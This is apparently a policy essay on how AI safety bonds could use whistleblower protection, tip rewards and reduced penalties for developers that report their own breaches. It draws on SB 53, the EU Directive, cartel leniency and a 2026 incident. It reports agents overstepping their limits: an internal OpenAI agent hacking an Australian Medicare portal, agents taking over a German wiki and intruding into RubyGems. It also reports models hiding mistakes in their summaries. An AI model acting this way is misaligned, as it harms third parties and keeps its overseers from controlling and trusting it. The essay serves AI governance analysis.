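A precise request also tells the developer that somebody has talked. If only four people knew the queue's name, the developer has four suspects. The adjudicator can hide the important entries among hundreds of others by asking for the start times of every test job between February 20 and March 20. It should also get the cloud company's records before the developer knows what the adjudicator is looking for, since a dishonest developer could change the log.

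A claimant might invent an insider to justify a search, so the source should have to speak to the adjudicator, or to a lawyer who can confirm that she worked for the developer.

### Testing a source whose name the developer doesn't know

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a channel that a bond could copy. People who work with providers of general-purpose AI models can send the EU's AI Office a report and documents without giving their names, then answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox.

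An adjudicator could use an inbox like this to ask the source questions that an outsider couldn't answer, then check her answers against the records. If it asks five questions with four plausible answers each, someone guessing has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting them all right. A perfect score shows that the source had access to the developer's systems, but she could still be lying about March 3.

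The developer needs a fair chance to reply, but it can't cross-examine an insider it can't identify. If it knew who she was, it might be able to show that she was on leave that week or had since joined a rival. A neutral lawyer could learn her name, check her job and any conflicts of interest, and put the developer's written questions to her. The Directive also gives the accused side the right to be heard and to see its file, and requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information.

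In *Doorson v. Netherlands* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that a criminal conviction should not rest solely or decisively on anonymous statements, even with safeguards like these. The same limit would be sensible for a claim on a bond with $500 million at stake, though that isn't a criminal case. An anonymous report could then justify a demand for records but not, by itself, a forfeiture.

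### Whom the law protects

| Law in force | Whom it protects | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague responsible for such risks who can investigate |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee who reports a violation of law | A government agency, a manager, a colleague who can investigate, or a public body holding an inquiry |
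| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | The employer's reporting channel, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
| US trade-secret immunity | Employees, contractors and consultants | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court in a sealed filing |

In California, the engineer's protection could depend on whether the developer's published safety framework contains the same promise as its bond. Breaking the bond is a breach of contract, not a violation of a statute. But if the promise is also in the framework, breaking it violates SB 53, and Kodama and Chen explain that any employee based in California can then report it to a government agency or a manager. The bond should therefore require the developer to repeat its promises in its framework.

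Without that, SB 53 protects the engineer only if she reasonably believes that the developer is creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who learned that a harmless model was tested a week late could hardly claim to believe there was such a danger.

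SB 53 is also unclear about which employees it covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. The law leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, although developers often hire them to test models. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, but lawmakers removed that protection, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

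Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies could probably work out who sent a report, especially if few employees can use the channel, and notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop them from trying.

The burden of proof helps the engineer if the developer fires her. Under SB 53 (text on FindLaw), she has to show that her report was more likely than not a "contributing factor". The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If a judge thinks it 60% likely that the report contributed and 60% likely that the developer would have fired her anyway, she wins, because the developer's 60% falls short of the 75% working figure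 for clear and convincing evidence.

A judge can also temporarily block an employee's dismissal if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other employees from speaking up. The developer can't get the order paused while it appeals. But the Institute for Law & AI calls the $10,000 fine for retaliation meagre compared with the $1 million maximum for other violations, so the threat of a lawsuit by the employee is probably a stronger deterrent.

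An employer usually has most of the evidence about why it fired someone. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove this was retaliation.

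The EU Directive goes further than SB 53. Once a worker proves that she made a report and then suffered some harm, such as dismissal, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds. Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive has explicitly covered violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. But according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), it protects people from retaliation if their contracts are under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office, but the Directive wouldn't stop her employer from firing her. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have also promised not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities.

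The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't stop an employer from firing them, and it doesn't excuse breaking into a computer system.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would fill some of these gaps. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal AI law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was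 still pending in early November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, a sponsor would have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections and that many of them want closer oversight of AI companies. That could help the bill, though the bill would also compete with many other proposals.

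### Telling the bond's adjudicator

None of these laws clearly protects an engineer who reports to a private adjudicator, such as an arbitrator or an expert panel. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers in the autumn of 2026, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that California law protects employees when they tell the government or someone inside the company, but "not when they disclose information to private third parties or the press" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He thought that reports to outside AI safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection.

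There is a reasonable case for that as a general rule, because a company could hardly keep a secret if any employee could send it to any outside group. The case is much weaker for a bond, because the developer agreed to let the adjudicator decide whether it had kept its promise.

The parties could send disputes to a court instead of an arbitrator. California's general law protects employees who testify before a public body holding a hearing. A court arguably qualifies, but a private arbitrator doesn't. The trade-secret immunity might apply in an arbitration, because it extends to sealed documents in a lawsuit "or other proceeding", but relying on this would be risky for the engineer.

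Alternatively, the bond could appoint an independent office to run the developer's internal reporting channel and pass reports about the evaluations to the adjudicator. The Directive allows an outside company to run such a channel, so for staff with European contracts, telling that office would count as an internal report. SB 53 also requires an internal process, but it protects staff from retaliation only if they report to the recipients it lists, which don't include outside contractors.

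A clause in the bond would be more reliable. In it, the developer would promise not to retaliate against staff who report to the adjudicator, and would release them from confidentiality for those reports. The employees haven't signed the bond, so they would need an explicit right to enforce these promises, preferably repeated in their employment contracts. The clause could borrow the Directive's presumption and add a separate forfeiture for retaliation of, say, $10 million, which is 1,000 times the California fine.

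### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

The Wall Street Journal traced the dismissals to a September 1 news story, which claimed that a new technique made GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom METR had engaged to help read the transcripts. OpenAI fired all three researchers a week later.

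OpenAI says the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company hadn't approved Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which information it believes the researchers mishandled.

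In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the leak. They point out that the news story undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that humans can't monitor. They say Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's rules while the company was still writing them. They also say Balesni had discussed his work on the agreement with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from what he shared. By their account, Wang had asked IT to remove her access to an executive's inbox, accidentally opened a sensitive email there, and reported it within minutes. The spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself, so its objection to Wang is unclear. Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to reporters.

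*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. But a company can work with outside evaluators and still object to staff discussing its secrets on private phones. The leak investigation centered on model architecture, which Anthropic also keeps from METR.

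An outsider can't tell who is right. OpenAI has the investigation file, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. The messages that disappeared might have cleared the researchers or proved OpenAI's case, but nobody can produce them. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", but they left the researchers without a record of their own conduct.

The researchers would probably have trouble claiming whistleblower protection for what they told outside groups. Balesni might have a stronger claim for what he said inside the company. If he reasonably believed he was reporting a legal violation or a catastrophic danger to someone with authority over him, and could show that the report contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. The letter doesn't make this claim, and a model that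 is harder to monitor doesn't necessarily break any law.

The most important effect for the bond may be on the staff who remain. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. OpenAI has since let outside assessors in, but Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without being pre-approved. An engineer who knew about early use could hardly raise it with Apollo in private. An adjudicator therefore shouldn't treat an assessor's clean report as evidence that staff had nothing to disclose.

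A developer could prevent some of this with a short written rule that lets any employee tell an assessor when a model was first used, which version was tested and who approved it, but not about the model's architecture. These conversations should happen on a system that keeps a copy outside the developer's control, so that either side can later prove what somebody disclosed.

### Paying for tips

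Legal protection at best leaves an insider no worse off. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. An engineer who stood to lose the same amount and thought a claim on the bond had a 20% chance of succeeding would need a reward of more than about $10 million to come out ahead on average.

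The best-known reward program belongs to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Congress set it up in 2010. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2 billion. Anonymous tipsters can qualify if a lawyer represents them.

Many of the tips are of little use. The SEC received about 25,000 in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It made awards to 47 people that year, although most awards relate to tips from earlier years.

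There is better evidence that rewards bring out real cases. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often lets them sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. In other industries they exposed 14%. Health care differs in many other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, found that after court rulings made such lawsuits more attractive to whistleblowers, they filed more suits and a larger share ended in settlement, which would be surprising if the money mainly attracted baseless claims.

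Congress has considered rewards for reporting one AI-related offense, breaching export controls. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* describes bills that would pay people who report these breaches, including people who aren't US citizens. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no rewards.

Suppose 100 developers have posted bonds and 20 are in breach. As in the earlier example, insiders report half of the developers in breach and 5% of the compliant ones, which gives 10 true tips and 4 false ones, so 71% are true. If a reward raises these rates to 80% and 10%, there are 16 true tips and 8 false ones, and 67% are true. The average tip is slightly less reliable, but insiders have exposed six more breaches. The four extra false tips would cost the developers about $400,000 in total if each could clear itself for $100,000. The reward works only because a tip leads to a demand for records.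 If the adjudicator could order forfeiture on a tip alone, four more compliant developers could each lose $500 million.

Delay is a more serious problem. Suppose the engineer learns on March 1 that her team plans to start using the model before the evaluations. If she objects, her manager may run them first, and there will be no breach and no reward. If she waits two days for the breach and then reports it, a 10% reward would pay her $50 million. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and the bond could go further by paying nothing to anyone who knew about a planned breach and didn't object. It could also pay, say, $1 million for a documented warning that prevents a breach.

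A private reward also has a legal problem that the SEC's program doesn't. American lawyers generally may not pay a witness to the facts a fee that depends on the outcome, and no statute would make an exception for the bond. The bond should therefore pay for the tip and not for testimony. The money should come from a fund that the claimant doesn't control, and the tipster should receive it only if the developer's own records or an independent source proves the breach. A tipster would then gain nothing by exaggerating or forging a document.

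The reward also needs a limit. A developer might refuse to sign a bond that offered any employee $50 million for evidence against it, and staff might start to treat one another as informants. A reward of $10 million to $15 million would compensate the engineer in this example for the risk and still be no more than 3% of the bond.

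## Should a developer that reports its own breach forfeit less?

If an engineer exposes early use of a model, the developer can forfeit the whole $500 million. The developer could report the breach first, but it has no reason to if it would forfeit just as much. Leniency gives it a reason by reducing the sanction for a party that reports its own violation. The reduction has to be large enough to persuade the developer to report, but small enough that breaking the promise remains unprofitable.

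### The price of keeping quiet

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how to set the reduced sanction. In the usual economic model of enforcement, someone weighs the gain from a violation against the sanction multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a developer that has skipped its evaluations and keeps quiet has a 30% chance of losing a claim on the bond. Its expected forfeiture is

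0.30 × $500 million = $150 million

If the bond charges $149 million for a breach that the developer reports itself, reporting costs the developer $1 million less than it would expect to lose by staying silent. The offer barely weakens deterrence, because a breach becomes profitable at a gain of just over $149 million instead of $150 million. But the claimant now learns of every breach instead of three in ten.

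The 30% is the chance that somebody notices the breach and the claimant can then prove it. Any rule that makes a breach easier to prove therefore raises the charge a developer will agree to pay.

Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits of self-reporting. The first is lower enforcement costs, because nobody has to detect a violator who has come forward. Suppose 100 developers have bonds, 20 are in breach, and an inspector examines 30 developers a year at $2 million each. If the 20 report themselves, the inspector can examine 24 of the remaining 80, which keeps the inspection rate at 30% and saves $12 million a year. The second is less risk, since a developer that reports pays a known sum instead of facing a 30% chance of losing $500 million.

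For a safety bond, prompt notice of the breach probably matters more than either. If the developer reports early use on March 3, the adjudicator can stop that use until the evaluations have run.

When the scheme works, however, the inspector examines 24 developers a year and finds nothing, because every developer in breach has already reported. Whoever pays for the inspections will then want to cut them. If the cuts reduce the chance that a developer in breach loses a claim to 10%, the expected cost of staying silent is only $50 million, and developers will stop reporting.

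### Charges that are too low or too high

Suppose rewards and legal protection bring more insiders forward, and the chance that a silent developer loses rises from 30% to 60%. Its expected forfeiture doubles to $300 million, so the charge for reporting its own breach can rise to $299 million and the developer will still report. If the charge stays at $149 million, the developer will also report, but it will forfeit no more than before, and much of the benefit of more insiders coming forward will be lost.

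| Chance that a silent developer loses | Expected cost of silence | Charge for reporting | Does it report? | Gain above which a breach pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $150 million | $149 million | Yes | $149 million |
| 30% | $150 million | $200 million | No | $150 million |
| 60% | $300 million | $149 million | Yes | $149 million |
| 60% | $300 million | $299 million | Yes | $299 million |

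A developer might gain $200 million by using its model two weeks early. With a 60% chance of losing and no discount for self-reporting, it would keep its promise. If the charge for a self-reported breach were $149 million, it would break the promise, report itself the same day and come out $51 million ahead. A charge that is too high does less damage than one that is too low, because the bond still deters breaches as well as it would with no discount.

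The drafters won't know a developer's true chance of losing, and it will differ between developers. If some have a 10% chance of losing and others 60%, only the second group will report when the charge is $149 million. The developers that are best at hiding breaches will keep quiet, and the discount will go to those that were likely to lose anyway.

A developer can also wait for a warning, such as notice of an inspection, before it reports. Suppose a warning comes in time in half the cases where the developer would eventually lose. Waiting then has an expected cost of about $97 million (a 15% chance of losing $500 million plus a 15% chance of paying $149 million). That is well below the $149 million for reporting at once, so the developer waits. The discount therefore has to shrink sharply once someone else is investigating.

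A developer may also not know that it is in breach. Suppose there is a one in five chance that some team has used a model early, and finding out would cost $5 million. If the charge is $149 million, finding a breach saves the developer only $1 million compared with not knowing, so it won't look. The search is worth its cost only if the charge is below $125 million. A charge of $120 million would be low enough, but it would reduce the deterrent by $30 million for every developer, including those that break the promise on purpose.

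### Why cartels confess

Leniency has its best record against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. The US Department of Justice had offered leniency since 1978 and received about one application a year. In 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, and possible after one had begun. It also extended immunity to executives who cooperate. Applications rose to more than one a month.

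More confessions don't prove that a leniency program worked, since nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, addressed this by modeling how the number of discoveries should change over time. For example, if authorities catch 10 of 100 active cartels a year and leniency raises the rate to 16%, they catch 16 in the first year. Later the count should fall below 10, because fewer cartels remain and fewer companies dare to start one.

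Miller applied the model to every US cartel indictment and information (a formal charge filed without a grand jury) from 1985 to 2005 and found a pattern consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence. The estimated effects were roughly 60% more detection and 60% less cartel formation. However, these estimates rest on one policy change in one country, and any other change in cartel enforcement around 1993 would be counted as an effect of leniency.

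Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. The European Commission's first leniency program, introduced in 1996, produced no detectable drop in collusion in data through 2003, though those data cover little time after a major revision in 2002. In laboratory experiments, leniency generally reduces the number of cartels, but in some experiments the cartels that still form charge higher prices.

The cartel program works because each member fears that another will confess first. Suppose two companies each expect $100 million more in profit from their cartel, and each faces a $500 million fine if caught, with a 10% chance that the authorities find out unaided. If each trusts the other, silence is worth $100 million minus an expected fine of $50 million, so both keep quiet. But if one confesses first, the other pays $500 million. A company that thinks the chance of this is above about 9% does better to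 confess first and pay nothing.

Complete immunity can work against cartels because it destroys trust between the members and gets the authorities evidence against everyone else. A single developer that skipped its evaluations has no accomplice who can confess first, so complete immunity from forfeiting its bond would reveal only its own breach. Price-fixing executives in the United States can also go to prison, and a confession can save them from it, whereas a lost bond only costs the developer money.

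The developer's own staff are the nearest thing to a rival who might report first. If the discount ends when an engineer reports the breach, managers who know that ten people saw the early use have a reason to report it quickly. They also have a reason to frighten those ten people into silence, so a bond with a discount needs a clause against retaliation even more than a bond without one.

### Factories that audit themselves

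Pollution is a closer match, since a factory that breaks its permit usually does so alone. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy, which NMFRC's *Looking for Trouble?*, a guide for metal-finishing companies, describes as a formal statement of incentives and not a law. The EPA waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it and meets several other conditions. If the company meets all the conditions except the systematic audit, the EPA waives 75% of the punitive part. In both cases the EPA can still collect whatever the company gained by violating the rules.

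The EPA has counted the disclosures as a success. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed with those the agency caught through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically relatively minor, and more likely than those the agency caught to involve a failure to file reports. Companies that audit themselves may have only minor violations to find, or they may confess to the paperwork violations and quietly fix the emissions. The number of self-reports is therefore a poor measure of how many serious violations the agency learned of.

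Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile moved enforcement away from these companies, so the improvement wasn't simply a response to closer watching. But companies choose whether to disclose, and those already cleaning up may be more willing to. The study therefore can't show that leniency caused the improvement.

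A 2008 version of the work is less reassuring for a bond. Toffel and Short reported that accidental releases of toxic pollution fell at self-policing facilities with clean records, but they found no evidence of a fall at facilities with worse histories. An inspector might be right to relax after a developer's first self-report, but shouldn't after the third.

### Pilots and airlines

Aviation has a different kind of scheme, for individuals. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names. NASA runs the scheme because aviation workers didn't trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licenses. A pilot who reports within 10 days can still be found in violation, but the FAA waives the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent, it involved no crime or accident, and the pilot had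 no violations in the previous five years.

The scheme has collected more than two million reports, which have exposed confusing charts, procedures and cockpit layouts. The reports can't show how often a mistake happens, because nobody knows how many people don't report. There is also no control group of countries or years for estimating how many crashes the reports prevented.

AI developers could use a reporting scheme like this for near misses. It wouldn't help a claimant, because a report without names can't establish which developer broke its promise, and people would stop reporting if an adjudicator could trace reports to them.

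The FAA's program for airlines is closer to the bond. An airline can avoid a fine if it discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops it immediately and agrees to a lasting fix. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 planes. It then kept flying them for about 1,450 more flights, although the program required it to stop. The FAA supervisor who received the report was too friendly with the airline and allowed this. Two FAA inspectors exposed the violation, and in 2008 the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine, which Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

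### Conditions for a discount

The bond could start with a $120 million charge for a breach the developer reports itself, and make the discount depend on five conditions.

A developer has to report promptly but will want time to check its facts, so the bond should set separate deadlines for the first notice and the full report. American antitrust lawyers can ask for a "marker", which holds a company's place in line while it investigates. A developer could likewise send a two-line notice within five days and have 30 more days to finish the report.

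The penalty for reporting a breach late can't be severe. The charge can rise by $1 million for each day of delay, but only to about $149 million, because above $150 million a developer that has missed the deadline is better off not reporting.

The report also has to be complete, or the developer could disclose a late test and hide a failed one. The simplest rule is that the discount covers only what the developer reports, and the developer forfeits the full amount if it knew about a related breach and left it out.

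The developer must report before anyone else discovers the breach. But it may not know that an engineer has already contacted the adjudicator, and if it reports honestly the next day, it should still get some reduction. If the engineer's tip has raised the chance of losing to 80%, staying silent has an expected cost of $400 million, so a second, much higher charge of $350 million for late reporters would still give the developer a reason to cooperate.

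To qualify for the discount, a developer must have preserved its records. A developer that could cut its chance of losing to 20% by deleting the transcripts would delete them, because its expected loss of $100 million would be less than the $120 million charge for reporting itself. The discount therefore works only if the bond already treats a missing transcript as a skipped evaluation.

The last condition is repair. If a test was late, the developer stops using the model until the evaluations have run, and an inspector confirms this. That confirmation was missing at Southwest. If the breach affected outsiders, the developer has to tell them directly.

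### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

A real disclosure from 2026 shows how these conditions would apply. It concerned a break-in, which the invented bond doesn't cover, but a bond backing a promise to keep agents contained might well have a clause like this.

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on nearly 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that early on June 19, Australian time, the agent hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10.

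OpenAI reported the intrusion before the agency discovered it, which counts strongly in OpenAI's favor. Nothing in the messages suggests that the agency had noticed. The harm was also small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". It also quotes OpenAI's statement that its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

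OpenAI did not report the breach promptly. It emailed the agency 29 days after August 12. That is a fairer measure than the 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, which counts from the intrusion, because a developer can't report what it hasn't found. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". That can explain why a full account took a month, but not why OpenAI sent no short warning in the first week. The agency took the portal offline only on September 15, five days after the email. Under the scale above, a delay of 29 days would have raised the charge from $120 million to $149 million.

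OpenAI also sent the report to the wrong place, an inbox for security tips from the public that staff checked once a day. In the email, OpenAI called the problem a "security vulnerability" and said a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. A researcher would describe a bug in someone else's software this way. OpenAI's policy for such reports, the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, does not commit to a strict timeline for publication. That is reasonable when a company has found a flaw, but less reasonable when its own agent has exploited it.

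The evidence on whether OpenAI's report was complete is mixed. The email listed what the agent had read and mentioned a small test file it had created, and OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports should be timely, comprehensive and sent to the right address, and that OpenAI's was not, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report citing the broadcaster ABC. Services Australia spent days checking its logs against the email. The government also began a forensic investigation, which should show whether OpenAI left anything out.

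According to the prime minister, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that its protocols "were not up to scratch here". A named contact and a requirement to phone would have fixed most of the problem. So would a rule that a notice counts only when the recipient acknowledges it, though the developer would need protection from a recipient who delays.

The start of the reporting period is harder to set. If the period starts when the developer records an incident, staff have a reason to delay recording it. If it starts when the incident happens, OpenAI would have been late before it knew about the incident. The best compromise may be to start it with the first message in which any employee raises the possibility of a breach, since an inspector can look for that message later.

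### OpenAI's own deadlines

Six days after the email, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the voluntary framework in which it promised to err on the side of transparency. Any employee can flag an incident, and the safety teams sort incidents into three tracks. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, but has set no fixed timetable for complex cases.

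The serious incidents are mostly in the last group. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that any case affecting a third party does too, with an initial notice "as soon as possible". Flexibility is reasonable because publishing a vulnerability in somebody's server before they have fixed it invites more intruders. But that risk also makes it more urgent to warn the owner, and a publication deadline doesn't ensure that the owner is warned.

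The framework came with six reports, covering, for instance, models that hid mistakes in their summaries or uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates from May 25 to August 9, so OpenAI had known of some of these cases for 114 days. The reports left out the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI had also known about since August. OpenAI had some justification, because the portal had gone offline only the day before. Two days later a Services Australia official wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The selection still resembles the EPA's, since the published cases were mostly less serious and the break-in stayed private.

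Other incidents would have earned no discount. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had stayed quiet for weeks about agents that took over a wiki as a message board. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public. OpenAI said the wiki episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior already reported. A company that decides what counts as an incident will often find a reason like this not to report, so a bond should list the reportable events.

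### Where the law already requires a report

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
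| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Misalignment that OpenAI decides to publish | 6 or 12 business days, and none for complex cases |

A reporting deadline applies only to the events a rule lists. The Medicare intrusion injured nobody, so it probably wasn't reportable under SB 53 unless the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the EU Code, OpenAI might have had until August 17, but it could argue that the breach wasn't serious or that the Code didn't cover an internal model. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki case doesn't fit the Code's categories cleanly either. None of these rules requires a developer to report that it ran an evaluation late, so a discount in the bond for self-reporting would still give developers a reason to disclose that.

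A discount for reporting a breach can be the same as a penalty for concealing it, so leniency need not reward a company for doing what the law demands. The earlier bond forfeits $500 million for a breach but charges a developer that reports it $149 million. A bond that forfeits $149 million for any breach and another $351 million for concealing it has the same effect on every developer. Where reporting is compulsory, leniency means keeping a clear gap between the totals for reported and concealed breaches.

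SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation and doesn't mention self-reporting, so a developer that reports its own breach has to trust the attorney general to ask for less. Suppose a large developer broke its own framework and this led to a reportable incident. If it reports the incident, it risks up to $1 million for breaking the framework. If it conceals the incident and gets caught, it risks up to $2 million for two violations. With a 30% chance of getting caught, silence costs at most $600,000 on average.

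OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU Code, has a section on external reporting of critical safety incidents. Failing to follow that section could itself violate SB 53, but the penalty would again be at most $1 million.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to leniency, though not for providers of general-purpose models, the companies that matter most here. When national authorities fine a company under Article 99, the factors they consider include whether it reported the infringement itself, how far it cooperated, and what it did to reduce the harm. The Commission fines providers of general-purpose models under Article 101, where it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and commitments made under a code of practice. Article 101 doesn't mention self-reporting.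 The Commission could still treat it as relevant to proportionality, but a developer can't count on that.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act lists self-reporting as a factor in setting fines but doesn't specify how much it counts. The European Commission's cartel leniency program is more useful to a company deciding whether to confess because it publishes the reductions. The first company to report can avoid a fine entirely, and the next one that adds significant evidence gets a 30% to 50% reduction.

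Compulsory reporting can also be slow. Services Australia, which had to wait for OpenAI's email, has been slow to send its own notices to the privacy regulator. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the federal auditor found that 117 of the agency's 165 notices (71%) came 50 or more days after it learned of the breach.

### Texas and the firm that finds its own violation

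Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, goes further than reducing the penalty. Under the Act, a company may not be found liable if it discovers a violation through testing, including adversarial testing, or through feedback from others. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk-management framework. The company doesn't have to tell the state about the violation. Separately, the attorney general must give any company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

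The law excuses violations that a company's own testing uncovers. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the charge is zero, and the company doesn't even have to report the violation to the state. This is less generous than it sounds, because most of the Act's prohibitions cover only intentional acts, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. A company that is surprised by a test result probably didn't intend it, and so had little to fear. The rule may still be useful for reassuring lawyers who would otherwise advise against testing.

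Copying it into the bond would be a mistake, because the bond penalizes a missing test, and a developer could almost always say that its own internal review had discovered the omission. Its protection for exploratory tests is worth borrowing, so that a developer that finds an unexpected ability through a test it never promised to run isn't penalized for running it.

### Does a discount sell breaches cheaply?

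A company that knows it can use its model early for $149 million might treat the charge as a fee. A manager who would never gamble on losing $500 million might approve a payment of $149 million, so the deterrent would be weaker, even though a breach already cost $150 million on average. The remedy is to raise the charge. A developer that fears the gamble will pay more than $150 million to avoid it, so the charge can exceed that amount and the developer will still report.

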